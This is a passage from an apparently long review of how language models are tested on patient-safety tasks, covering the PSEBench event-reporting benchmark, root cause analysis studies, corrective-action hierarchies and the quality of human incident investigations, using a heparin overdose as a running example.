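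| Died without an autopsy, and the clinical team could not rule out the overdose | Yes | Hospitals should report unless they have grounds to blame something else |

The nurse, the vials and the software are the same in every row. The legal test depends mostly on the outcome, so a hospital can't tell from a "no" how dangerous its drug drawer is. A model that triages every incident correctly has done only a narrow part of systems-based patient safety reasoning, though hospitals need that part done.

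### How PSEBench turns a law into test cases

*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 5,074 invented incidents built around the 29 Minnesota events. A model has to decide whether each incident is reportable. The researchers wrote down the conditions for each verdict and then generated incidents to fit them, so the correct verdict for each one was known without experts having to label thousands of reports.

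Han and colleagues record the conditions in a "clause card". Each card describes one set of cases that have the same verdict for the same legal reasons, and has seven parts, written *c* = (*s*, *B*, *E*, *ρ*, *y*, *G*, *Φ*). The right-hand column below illustrates the heparin case and is modelled on a card they published for the same clause.

| Part | What it holds | Heparin example |
|---|---|---|
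| *s*, event type | The kind of event the card covers | An overdose that led to death or serious injury |
| *B*, boundary conditions | True-or-false conditions that together settle the verdict | Death or serious injury: true. The overdose probably contributed: true. The dose was an error: true |
| *E*, event elements | Concrete facts to fill in | Intended dose, dose given, outcome, time in intensive care, evidence of cause |
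| *ρ*, mapping | Which facts settle which condition | Outcome and time in intensive care settle "serious injury" |
| *y*, verdict | The correct answer | Reportable |
| *G*, legal basis | The passages that support the verdict | The medication clause, the guidance on medication errors, and the definitions of "serious injury" and "associated with" |
| *Φ*, constraints | Rules that keep the facts consistent | If the patient died, leave the injury field empty |

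OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted the cards. For each clause, it copied every relevant passage of the law and guidance word for word, then proposed cards that did not overlap and together covered the clause. People audited and corrected the drafts. This produced 146 cards for complete cases; 45 lead to "reportable" and 101 to "non-reportable".

To make the incidents varied and realistic, the researchers took de-identified reports from the Japan Council for Quality Health Care, translated them with a language model and sorted them by topic. They paired each card with 25 of these reports. For each pairing, GPT-5.2 filled in the card's facts, using the setting and clinical detail from the report. The same model, given a separate prompt, checked the facts against the card. If the facts failed this check, the model tried again, up to three times.

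Once the facts passed, the model wrote them up as a narrative. The model then extracted the facts from the narrative, using a separate prompt that did not include the originals, and a final check compared the two sets. A narrative failed if it lost or changed an important fact, or if it stated whether the event was reportable. About 95% of the attempted complete cases, or 3,455, remained.

The 1,362 missing-information cases are versions of these cases with a decisive fact removed, so the remaining facts fit either verdict. They were harder to write, and only two-thirds of the successful ones passed on the first attempt. In the published example, a patient's heart stops ten minutes after a dose of promethazine, an anti-nausea drug. The case withholds the fact that the hospital's records already showed a heart-rhythm problem that made the drug dangerous for this patient. The checker rejected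 an early draft that named the type of abnormal rhythm that followed, under a rule on the card, because an informed reader could have inferred the hidden risk from it.

The remaining 257 cases are uncertain because the law doesn't settle whether the incident must be reported, even though all the facts are given. The medication clause, for instance, sets no limit on what counts as a "reasonable" difference in judgement. If a physician deliberately ordered an unusually high dose of heparin, the patient bled, and the hospital's cardiologists defended the dose while its haematologists called it an error, a model should abstain. All 257 cases come from just 11 cards.

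### Asking or answering

The model under test receives the incident, the full text of the law and guidance, and instructions. At each turn it must either ask one specific question or give a final answer. GPT-5.2 answers the questions using the card's list of facts. It refuses vague questions, and if asked about something that isn't on the list, it replies that it has no record of it. After at most ten turns, the model under test must answer "reportable", "non-reportable" or "uncertain", name the clause if the event is reportable, cite the passages it relied on and explain its reasoning. Under the instructions, it should answer "uncertain" only when there is a gap in the law, and should ask if a fact is missing.

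Suppose the narrative of the heparin case describes the vials, the dose and the discovery of the error, but not what happened to the patient. A good model would ask whether the patient needed a higher level of care, and for how long. On learning that the patient had bled and spent 72 hours in intensive care, it would answer "reportable" and cite the medication clause. If it instead asked whether the day nurse knew about the stronger vials, it would learn nothing, because the card contains only facts that bear on the verdict. PSEBench therefore measures how well a model seeks the information needed for a legal decision, and gives no credit for the questions an investigator would ask about the ward.

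The story as first told would not work as a PSEBench case, because twenty minutes after the injection nobody could know whether serious injury would follow, and in PSEBench someone always has the missing fact. The checker also rejects any narrative that describes a withheld fact as pending or unknown, although real reports routinely include such wording and it is a useful cue to wait.

Han and colleagues score each model on eight metrics:

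| Metric | What it measures | Cases counted | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | Correct final verdicts | All | 90.2 | 94.6 |
| Clause accuracy | Correct clause named | Reportable events that the model called reportable | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| Evidence citation F1 | Match between the passages cited and the card's legal basis | Correct verdicts | 66.4 | 74.3 |
| Boundary condition hit rate | Conditions that the model's explanation uses correctly | Correct verdicts | 83.9 | 88.0 |
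| Missing case detection F1 | Asking when a fact is missing, and only then | All | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| Missing slot identification F1 | Match between the facts obtained and the facts withheld | Missing cases in which the model asked | 75.0 | 77.3 |
| Uncertainty detection F1 | Answering "uncertain" when the law is unclear, and only then | All | 12.8 | 79.7 |
| Reportable detection F1 | Answering "reportable" when the event is reportable, and only then | All | 86.9 | 91.7 |

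The third column matters when comparing rows. Han and colleagues calculate clause accuracy only on reportable events that the model had already recognised as reportable, which leaves out many of the difficult cases. This weakens their inference from the high clause accuracy that finding the right clause is easier than reaching the right verdict.

### An average that hides a failure

Han and colleagues tested 15 models. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of cases with missing information in which the model produced no questions.

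| Model | Overall accuracy | Complete | Missing | Uncertain | Asked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 65.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 66.5 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3 | 95.8 | 89.9 | 56.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 97.0 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8 | 92.7 | 79.2 | 26.8 | 40.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 82.0 | 46.3 | 21.0 |
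| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 92.4 | 70.0 | 37.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.0 | 88.8 | 67.9 | 6.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.7 | 82.6 | 72.2 | 21.0 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.9 | 82.0 | 57.3 | 12.5 | 77.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 (70B, medical) | 61.1 | 72.9 | 42.2 | 2.3 | 98.8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (24B) | 60.5 | 71.8 | 42.9 | 1.6 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 57.5 | 43.8 | 29.2 | 13.7 |
| MedGemma (27B, medical) | 51.3 | 60.3 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
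| HuatuoGPT-o1 (8B, medical) | 45.5 | 52.9 | 34.9 | 1.9 | 99.9 |

GPT-5's overall score looks respectable, but it recognised only 20 of the 257 uncertain cases. Its overall score is the average of its three results, weighted by the number of cases:

(3,455 × 0.970 + 1,362 × 0.887 + 257 × 0.078) / 5,074 = (3,351 + 1,208 + 20) / 5,074 = 90.2%

Uncertain cases make up 5% of the benchmark, so they have little effect on the total score, just as systems questions have little effect on a licensing exam score. GPT-5 would still have scored 89.9% if it had missed every uncertain case. If the three types of case counted equally, GPT-5 would score 64.5% and GPT-5.5 would score 85.4%, but their published totals differ by only 4.4 points.

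We should be careful with the uncertain scores, because the 257 cases come from only 11 cards and are not independent tests. If a model tends to get all the cases from a card right or all of them wrong, GPT-5.5's 66.5% amounts to about 7 cards out of 11, with a Wilson interval of 35% to 85%. GPT-5's result amounts to about 1 out of 11, with an interval of 2% to 38%. Even on this pessimistic view the intervals barely overlap, so GPT-5.5 is very probably better at recognising these gaps in the law, but we can't tell how much better.

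The missing-information scores also overstate how well some models do. GPT-5 asked a question in 73.8% of these cases but gave the right verdict in 88.7%, so in at least 14.9% of them, or about 200 cases, it reached the right verdict without asking for the deciding fact. For GPT-OSS-120B the figure is at least 45%. Once the fact is known, only two verdicts are possible, so a guess will often be right, and a right guess counts fully toward verdict accuracy. In a hospital, a model that guesses this way would eventually give a confident verdict when nobody had checked the patient's outcome.

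### Leaning towards "reportable"

When models failed to recognise that a case was uncertain, they mostly called it reportable. GPT-5 did so in 186 of the 257 cases and MedGemma in 253. Han and colleagues regard this as a serious fault because too many false alarms from a triage tool would overwhelm the staff who have to check them.

The models' lean toward reporting may partly come from the policy. MHA tells hospitals to report a death or serious injury when they cannot show that something else caused it, and a model might apply that advice to other kinds of doubt. An unnecessary report wastes some time, but a hospital that fails to report an event may break the law and skip the required root cause analysis. GPT-5 called 51 uncertain cases (20%) non-reportable and GPT-5.5 only 2, and this difference may matter more to a hospital than the number of unnecessary reports.

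### Right verdicts, incomplete evidence

Even when the strongest models got the verdict right, they often did not cite all the passages that supported it. GPT-5.5 had the best evidence F1, at 74.3%. Han and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right verdict for wrong or invented reasons.

This seems too harsh for the leading models. Among the six closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 74–89% of citations were correct, but they covered only 52–69% of the passages on the card. In the heparin case, a model might cite the medication clause and the definition of serious injury but omit the definition of "associated with" and the guidance on medication errors. Its precision would be 100%, its recall 50% and its F1 67%. A safety officer would have to fill in the rest of the argument, but none of the model's citations would be wrong. The same can't be said of the smaller HuatuoGPT,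 since only 11% of its citations were correct.

### Why the medical models did not ask

The three medical models almost never asked a question, although they were instructed to ask when a fact was missing. Han and colleagues suggest that clinical training discourages questions because it rewards confident, single-turn answers. But these models are also smaller or older than those at the top of the table, and either difference could explain the result.

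The smaller HuatuoGPT-o1 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers trained further on medical reasoning, so the two models have the same size and starting point. Llama asked no questions in 13.7% of the missing-information cases, while HuatuoGPT asked none in 99.9%. Size and age can't explain that difference. The larger 70B version of HuatuoGPT still asked no questions in 98.8% of the cases.

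However, Llama did not ask sensibly either. It asked four or more questions in 60% of the missing-information cases and rarely obtained the withheld fact. Its precision in detecting these cases implies that it also asked questions in about two-thirds of the cases where nothing was missing. The extra training therefore mostly removed a habit of asking questions rather than an ability to ask useful ones.

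The comparison also doesn't show that the medical content was the cause. Any training on problems with a single checkable answer might have had the same effect. MedGemma's developers used a different method, and Han and colleagues did not test the general model it is based on. Mistral-Small, a general model of similar size, produced no questions in 82.0% of cases, so some of MedGemma's lack of questions may have little to do with medicine.

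Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, studied a related problem with medical exam questions. They had a model remove the key details from each question, added an option to abstain, and tested the two changes separately and together. Models became much more uncertain when they could abstain, while removing key details had a much smaller effect. Neither larger model size nor instruction tuning consistently improved abstention. This fits the view that size alone doesn't fix the problem, though declining to choose an exam answer differs from asking for a fact. The effect of the abstain option also makes the medical models' results on PSEBench look worse, because they could always answer "uncertain" there and almost never did so correctly.

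A hospital should therefore not assume that a medical model is safer for triage. The evidence comes from three models, none of them frontier models, and a newer medical model might well behave differently.

### How far to trust the cases

Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases together, 30 of each type. On a five-point scale, they gave the narratives average ratings of 4.50 to 4.63 for realism and 3.87 to 4.20 for internal plausibility. They agreed with the assigned label in 28 of the 30 complete cases, 29 of the 30 missing-information cases and all 30 uncertain cases.

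The experts agreed with 28 of the 30 labels (Wilson interval 79% to 98%), which is reassuring but weaker evidence than it looks. They saw the assigned label before being asked whether they agreed with it, which makes agreement more likely. They also worked jointly, so we don't know how often two experts would have reached the same verdict independently. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the labels on 98.6% of complete cases, more often than the experts did. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that language models share an interpretation of the law that some specialists would dispute.

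That possibility matters because GPT-5.2 drafted the cards, wrote and checked the incidents, answered the questions and served as the model judge for the boundary conditions. Three of the 15 models under test belong to the same GPT-5 family. The scores show no obvious favouritism. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest verdict accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second to GPT-5.5 on the metric that GPT-5.2 judged. But if GPT-5.2 misread a passage of the guidance and the human auditors missed the error, every case from the resulting card would contain it.

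The incidents are also tidier than real reports, which Han and colleagues acknowledge can be disordered, ungrammatical and full of private abbreviations. Their length varies by type, averaging 170 words for complete cases, 109 for missing-information cases and 281 for uncertain ones, so a model trained on PSEBench could learn to recognise uncertain cases largely by their length. The benchmark also covers only Minnesota law, and a model that applies that state's 48-hour test well may not classify incidents correctly in a state that has no such test.

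Perhaps the biggest simplification is that a helpful source supplies the facts. In a hospital, someone has to search the patient's record or find the nurse who was on duty. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later test from a team that includes several of the PSEBench researchers, is closer to this. In it, 16 AI systems had to search real, de-identified patient records themselves to answer 750 questions, such as whether staff had followed a protocol. They could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". The heparin case needs an option like "lack of data" in its first twenty minutes.

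The systems answered between 65.3% and 76.1% of the questions correctly, and all of them too often gave a definite answer when they should have held back. When Chatrath and colleagues stopped counting correct answers that relied on a forbidden shortcut, the scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points and the ranking changed. The questions concern clinical audit, not legal reporting, so the lower scores don't measure how much PSEBench's tidy text and ready answers raise scores. The results do show that systems also tend to decide too soon when working with real records.

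## Finding root causes and choosing corrective actions

After a Minnesota hospital reports an event, it must carry out a root cause analysis to work out why the event happened and what to change. PSEBench can fix the right verdict for each incident in advance because the law largely determines it. The law doesn't determine causes, such as why a nurse picked up the wrong vial, so researchers who test models on root cause analysis compare the output with an analysis that people wrote or ask experts to rate it. Both methods depend on how well people do root cause analysis.

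### From a timeline to causal statements

*Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas et al., 2026) describes the usual steps for finding root causes. The hospital forms a team from several professions, which gathers the facts and puts them in chronological order. The team then asks "why" repeatedly, identifies the contributing factors and proposes corrective actions.

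In the heparin case, the timeline would start with the delivery of the stronger vials and end with the colleague who noticed the empty one. The team would then ask why the patient received 50,000 units, and why each event that contributed to the overdose happened. The nurse had drawn 5 mL from a vial that held 10,000 units per millilitre. The nurse used that vial because it was in the same drawer as the weaker ones and looked almost the same. Reading the label did not prevent the error because the order gave a volume, so there was no number of units to compare with the label. Nobody on the ward knows why the stronger stock was there, so someone has to ask the pharmacy.

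The team condenses the answers into causal statements that each link a condition to the event. One statement might be that the order displayed only a volume and the drawer held two look-alike strengths, so a nurse who picked up the wrong vial would probably give ten times the dose without noticing. "The nurse failed to check the vial" would be a poor causal statement, because the only remedy it suggests is to be more careful.

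*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes two common ways incident analyses fail. Some teams look for a single cause, a habit known as "root cause seduction". Others stop as soon as they find a human error.

A model that receives a written account can't do most of this work, such as opening the drawer or asking the day nurse what she knew. Published tests cover only the middle of the procedure, where the model identifies causes and proposes actions from facts that someone else has established.

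### Weak, intermediate and strong actions

A good list of causes protects nobody until the hospital changes something. To stress this, IHI renamed the process "root cause analyses and actions", or RCA2. Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) includes an action hierarchy based on one from the US Department of Veterans Affairs:

| Strength | Kinds of action | Examples in the toolkit | In the heparin case |
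|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changes to the building, forcing functions, simpler processes, standard equipment | Tubing that fits only the correct connector; bar coding when staff give drugs | Scan each vial against the order before the injection |
| Intermediate | Software changes, separation of look-alikes, more staff, fewer distractions, checklists | Storing look-alike drugs apart; two nurses calculating a high-risk dose independently | Store the two strengths apart; display the dose in units |
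| Weaker | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Caution labels; one person reviewing another's calculation | Retrain the nurse; put a reminder on the drawer |

Similar actions can fall at different levels. Having two nurses calculate a dose independently counts as intermediate, but having a second nurse check the first one's calculation counts as weaker, presumably because it is easy to agree with a number already on the page.

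Under the toolkit, teams should find at least one strong or intermediate action for every cause. Senior leaders then approve or replace each action, and a named person carries it out by a set date and measures the result.

Suppose the hospital's first plan is to send the night nurse on a medication safety course, email all staff a reminder to check vial strengths and put a sign on the drawer. All three are weaker actions, so the plan fails IHI's rule. It would also have done little to prevent the error, since the nurse presumably knew how to read a label and picked up the wrong vial by a slip. The course reaches only one nurse, and staff will soon stop noticing the sign.

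A second plan moves the stronger vials to a separate place and removes the software default, so that orders appear in units. Both actions are intermediate in strength, and each still helps if the other fails, because the overdose depended on both the mixed drawer and the display in millilitres.

Under the second plan, nurses would have to calculate a volume for every dose and may sometimes get it wrong, so the hospital should test the change before relying on it. The plan also doesn't address the one-minute handover or the stock that arrived without warning. The reminder email is still worth sending tonight, because IHI accepts weaker actions while staff prepare stronger ones.

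A grade of "strong" is a prediction that an action will work, not a measurement of its effect. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan, Weatherby and colleagues, 2025) leaves it to future research to measure whether system-focused recommendations reduce preventable harm. Some actions are also hard to grade. For example, removing the higher-strength vials from the ward could count as separating look-alikes, an intermediate action, or as standardising on one product, a stronger one.

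### Four models on nineteen radiation incidents

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of models on root cause analysis. They used 19 public cases from the Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System, a radiotherapy reporting system managed by the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO). Each case has a narrative of the incident, followed by causes, lessons and suggested actions from a national panel of senior experts. The researchers gave the models only the narrative and used the panel's text as the reference standard.

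The prompt followed guidance from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. It asked for a chronological sequence "including the three 'whys'", a cause and effect diagram, and causal statements. It then asked for lessons learned and suggested actions in short bullet points, "as many points as needed". It did not ask the model to rank its actions by strength or to say which facts were missing.

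To compare the texts automatically, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

and comes close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Five medical physicists also assessed the outputs, two per case, without knowing which model had written which. They estimated precision, here the share of the model's causes that matched the panel's, and recall, the share of the panel's causes that the model found. Separately, they judged what share of the model's causes were correct, whether or not the panel had listed them. They also recorded whether each output contained fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate information, which Wang and colleagues call hallucination, and rated its quality from 1 to 5.

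| Measure (average) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, whole text | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Similarity, root causes | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Causes judged correct | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Hallucination | 11% | 32% | 29% | 61% |
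| Quality of solutions (1–5) | 4.79 | 4.42 | 4.50 | 4.08 |
| Overall performance (1–5) | 4.82 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 3.76 |

The four models differed in hallucination, correctness and the physicists' ratings, and Gemini had the best average on all of these. They did not differ significantly in precision, recall, F1 or whole-text similarity. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for deciding what a hospital could use today.

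Similarity is the least informative of these measures. Two texts about the same radiotherapy incident share most of their vocabulary, whatever they conclude about its cause. In the heparin case, "the cause was the shared drawer, not poor training" and "the cause was poor training, not the shared drawer" would probably get a high similarity score. The researchers also give no baseline, such as the similarity between a model's analysis of one case and the panel's report on another, so we can't tell how much of the 0.80 comes from the subject matter.

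Gemini's average precision, the share of its causes that matched the panel's, was 70%, but the physicists judged 92% of its causes correct. Roughly three-quarters of its unmatched causes were therefore right in their view but absent from the panel's report, and a score based only on matches would have counted them as errors. However, the physicists knew about the department only from the published case, so they could judge whether understaffing was a plausible cause but not whether the department had been short of staff that day.

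Summaries of the study can blur this difference. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), a review that must have drawn on an earlier version of the work, credits the models with "matching human expert analysis with over 90% accuracy". The only comparable figure in the published results is Gemini's 0.92, which measures correctness as judged by the physicists. Gemini's scores for matching the panel's analysis are 0.70 and 0.80, and the other three models mostly scored lower.

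The hallucination rates correspond to 4, 12, 11 and 23 of 38 ratings per model, in table order. If we count each case only once, the Wilson interval is 3% to 31% for Gemini and 39% to 79% for o3. The difference between the two is real, but Gemini's 11% is too uncertain for a hospital to plan around. Wang and colleagues describe most fabrications as minor unsupported details that did not usually change the suggested actions, though they did not measure severity.

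The physicists also often disagreed about what counted as a fabrication. The published figures imply that at least one of them found a problem in 33 of the 76 outputs, but both found one in only 17.

One case described a routine alert during daily imaging, with no harm and no failure in the workflow. One model produced no root cause analysis, which experts later agreed was the right reading, but it failed every measure. The other three wrote analyses that the facts did not support. Wang and colleagues don't name the model that declined, but the averages and spreads of Gemini's ratings show that no physicist ever rated it below 4 out of 5. Presumably, then, Gemini was one of the three and its unsupported analysis got high marks.

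The narratives may also have made the task easier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the narratives may contain implicit clues to the causes, in which case the models were partly summarising. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *CloudIR-Bench* with reports on cloud service failures. They removed sentences that might reveal the cause, and two people independently annotated every report. Wang and colleagues don't describe a similar step.

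The cases were also public before the test, so the models may have seen the panel's answers in training. The researchers ran Gemini on two private incidents as a check, but had no expert analysis to compare its output with. They did not give the same narratives to a person, so it is unknown whether a physicist working from one page would have found more or less than 80% of the panel's causes.

Much the same team has already used a model on a larger scale, in *Quantitative Risk Assessment in Radiation Oncology via LLM-Powered Root Cause Analysis* (Wang, Najad-Davarani and colleagues, 2025). They had the model label 254 incidents from their own institution, then looked for statistical patterns in the labels. In 152 incidents, for instance, the labels for pre-treatment planning and procedural factors appeared together. This could reflect a weakness in the department or the model's tendency to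 label things as procedural. The abstract reports no comparison with experts' labels, so the study doesn't add to the evidence on accuracy.

### Why contributing factors are hardest to extract

Most incident reports are shorter and rougher than the published radiotherapy cases. Denecke and Paula, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Analysing Safety Risks in Healthcare Incident Reports*, worked with 10,063 German-language reports from Switzerland's national database of critical incidents. They chose Gemma-2, a small Google model that runs on a laptop, because hospitals may not want to send sensitive reports elsewhere. The model had to name the event, its cause and any contributing factors, using only information in the text. One researcher then checked 100 results by hand, and the other reviewed 20 of them.

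| | Correct | Incorrect | Incomplete | Not in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 90% | 7% | 3% | – |
| Causes | 84% | 6% | 7% | 3% |
| Contributing factors | 72% | 17% | 2% | 9% |

The paper's abstract gives 92% for events, but only the 90% in its results adds up with the other categories.

Accuracy falls along the chain of explanation, from what happened to its immediate cause and then to contributing factors, because reporters write down less about each step. They nearly always describe what happened and often give an immediate cause. But they may not know about contributing factors, such as how the ward stores its drugs, or may find them too familiar to mention. When a report omits them, the model has to leave the field empty or fill it with something typical of such incidents. In nine of the 100 reports, it filled the field even though the text described no contributing factor.

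One reporter wrote that a patient had received the wrong oxycodone product and added "monitoring of the patient", apparently meaning what staff did afterwards. The model listed "inadequate patient monitoring" and the lack of a double-check system as contributing factors. Both are common in medication errors, but neither was in the report. If a hospital counted such output across thousands of reports, it might wrongly conclude that it had a monitoring problem because the model had listed a common factor that the reports didn't mention.

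In another report, a patient arrived in the operating theatre wearing jewellery and carrying someone else's laboratory slip, although the ward had signed a form confirming that everything was in order. The model listed the jewellery and the slip as contributing factors, which only repeats the event. It omitted the signed form, the one detail that showed a failed defence. In a third report, a patient with poor kidney function developed kidney failure after taking a painkiller that can damage the kidneys. The model identified the drug as the cause, which is clinically sound, but did not consider how the patient came to receive it.

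Experts run into the same lack of information. In an abstract from ASTRO, reviewers agreed with a model's classification of causes in 79% of real incidents but were unsure about 10% because the reports contained too little detail. For those incidents, someone has to ask for the missing information, because a better model would not help.

Extraction works better when the text already states the causes. *Uncovering Patient Safety Trends with AI* (Children's Hospital Association, 2025) reports that patient safety officers validated 93% of the problems ChatGPT listed from safety reports, and that it listed two or three times as many as staff had by hand. The developers first had to stop ChatGPT from treating recommendations as facts, and then directed it to explicit statements of root cause. The 93% therefore measures how well ChatGPT found causes that someone else had already identified.

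### How good human investigations are

A reference standard written by people can be no better than their investigation, and researchers who have graded hospitals' investigations were mostly disappointed. *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* (2024) covers the corrective actions one US academic hospital chose after 67 events. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, analysed 300 investigations of the most serious incidents at 56 Australian health services. Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven older and seven newer investigations at an English mental health trust. Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *From safety science to operational reality*, graded recommendations from England's national patient safety investigators.

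| Investigations | Actions graded | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* | 148 | 56.8% | 24.3% | 10.1% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 | 43% | 51% | 6% |
| Challinor and colleagues, root cause analysis | 57 | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| Challinor and colleagues, systems-based | 136 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Peerally and colleagues | 39 | 92% | 8% | 0% |

Strong actions are rare on all of these scales, but the rows are not strictly comparable. Challinor and colleagues used a different scale, on which all training and policy changes fall into the lowest tier. Bowditch and colleagues counted changes to existing policies as medium, while IHI's toolkit gives updating a policy as an example of a weaker action. If we count those 250 policy-change classifications as weak, the weak share in Australia rises from 43% to about 62%, close to the American figure.

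In almost all of the Australian reports, the investigators claimed to have taken a systems approach. Yet 47% of the contributing factors they identified concerned people, 2% concerned the physical surroundings and 2% the world outside the organisation. They found only factors concerning people in 32 of the 300 reports, and no contributing factors in 70. On average, they identified about three factors per report. Bowditch and colleagues cite aviation research in which human factors specialists found 15 or 16.

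The 47% looks worse than it is, because the category includes the patient's own condition and communication within teams. A missed handover, for example, is a communication failure but hardly the fault of one careless individual. Factors specific to staff, such as their decisions, made up 17%. The small number of factors per report is better evidence that investigators stopped early.

The English comparison tests whether a better method leads to better actions. In 2023 the trust replaced root cause analysis with investigations based on SEIPS. The average score for taking a systems approach rose from 1.14 to 2 on a scale from 0 to 2, and investigators involved patients and families much more. But the actions did not get stronger. Under both methods, the most common action was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard, such as "Staff should ensure they record all clinical discussions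 within the patient record". There were seven reports of each kind, with more deaths among the newer ones, so the small rise in weak actions could easily be chance. The result still suggests that investigators can learn to write in systems terms long before they propose different remedies.

Investigators may have practical reasons for choosing weak actions. The national investigators told Peerally and colleagues that they had softened some recommendations after the organisations concerned called them unachievable. A national body may also reasonably recommend a policy and leave hospitals to build the stronger controls. At the American hospital, staff completed 97.6% of the weak actions but only 73.3% of the strong ones. A hospital can send an email in an afternoon, but new ordering software requires money and a supplier's cooperation.

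Investigators can improve, though. Lan and colleagues describe a group of Toronto hospitals that began setting aside time for recommendations during incident reviews and classifying each one as focused on people or on the system. The share focused on the system rose from 16% to 30%. Lan and colleagues are cautious about the cause, since the work stopped and started and staff may have misclassified some recommendations.

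### How likeness to human reports rewards weak analysis

If typical reports look like this, a model can get a high score by imitating their faults. Suppose the heparin investigation lists three causes: the night nurse did not read the label, the night nurse did not know about the new stock, and the day nurse did not mention it. Model A lists the same three, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1.

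Model B lists four causes: the shared drawer, the default display, a handover too short to mention the new vials, and stock that arrived without a warning. Only the handover matches, so its precision is 1/4, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.29. The other model has a higher F1 but recommends retraining the nurse, and a hospital that chose by F1 would buy that model.

Having experts judge whether each cause is correct removes the penalty, but it doesn't favour the deeper analysis. All three of Model A's causes are true, so both models would get full marks. To distinguish them, the experts would also have to judge how far each analysis goes beyond the last person to touch the vial.

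The risk is probably smaller in the radiotherapy test than in this example, because the reference came from a national panel rather than one busy department. However, nobody has graded the strength of the panel's suggestions, and senior investigators elsewhere have produced mostly weak ones. The risk is greater for a hospital that tunes a model on its own old reports. For example, a model trained on the Australian investigations would learn to leave contributing factors out of about one report in four.

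### The strength of the actions that models propose

No published study appears to have graded models' corrective actions on an action hierarchy, though several have come close. The physicists in the radiotherapy test rated whether solutions were reasonable, actionable and relevant, and a well-written retraining plan could score 5 on all three. *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents* reports that ChatGPT's reviews of critical incidents were hardly distinguishable from those written by people, which is a modest achievement because many human recommendations are weak. The raters in that study judged language, apparent expertise and logic.

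Kim, Harnick and colleagues (2026), in *Utilization of GPT for Enhanced Safety and Quality Review in Healthcare*, gave GPT-4 summaries of 11 root cause analyses of delayed deliveries and asked for common themes and ways to reduce risk. This took about 30 minutes, compared with more than eight hours for manual review. GPT-4 also flagged one case that did not belong in the set. The researchers report only "similarities in outcomes" between the two methods, so it is unclear whether both led to recommendations for a forcing function or for a training day.

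*Development of "WeaveBack"* describes a system that gives staff countermeasures from ten domains, on the grounds that general-purpose AI tends to drift towards advice such as "pay attention". That is plausible, since models learn from human writing, and *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* found that most of the proposals and actions in such reports were weak or vague, or lacked a specific step. The tendency still needs to be measured, though, and a model with the hierarchy in its prompt might do much better than one without it. Lan and colleagues name AI-drafted, system-focused recommendations as future work.

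A test could apply IHI's rule and count the share of causes for which a plan includes at least one intermediate or strong action. In the heparin case, the plan of retraining and reminders covers none of Model B's four causes, and the plan that separates the vials and changes the display covers two. Specialists could grade the hospital's own plan the same way, without knowing which plan came from a model.

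Such a score would need a feasibility check, or a model could earn full marks by proposing impractical actions, such as a new building or a custom-made vial, for every incident. It would also need to check that each action addresses the cause it is paired with. For example, bar coding is a strong action, but it would not have given the day nurse more time to hand over.

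## Harmful advice and missed context in patient cases

Root cause analysis examines an organisation after something has gone wrong. In other tests, a model reads a single patient's case and gives advice, and experts judge what harm the advice could do if followed. Some experts also judge whether the advice fits the way local clinics and hospitals deliver care. Advising on patients is closer to the everyday work of a clinical language model than analysing incidents, so a hospital may well cite such a test when it calls a model safe. But these tests mostly measure clinical judgement, and they test systems reasoning only when good advice depends on knowing how care works.

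### Medication reviews on NHS records

In a structured medication review, a clinician checks everything a patient takes for risks. The NHS does not have enough staff to do all the reviews it wants. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tried a model on this task using general practice (GP) records from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England.

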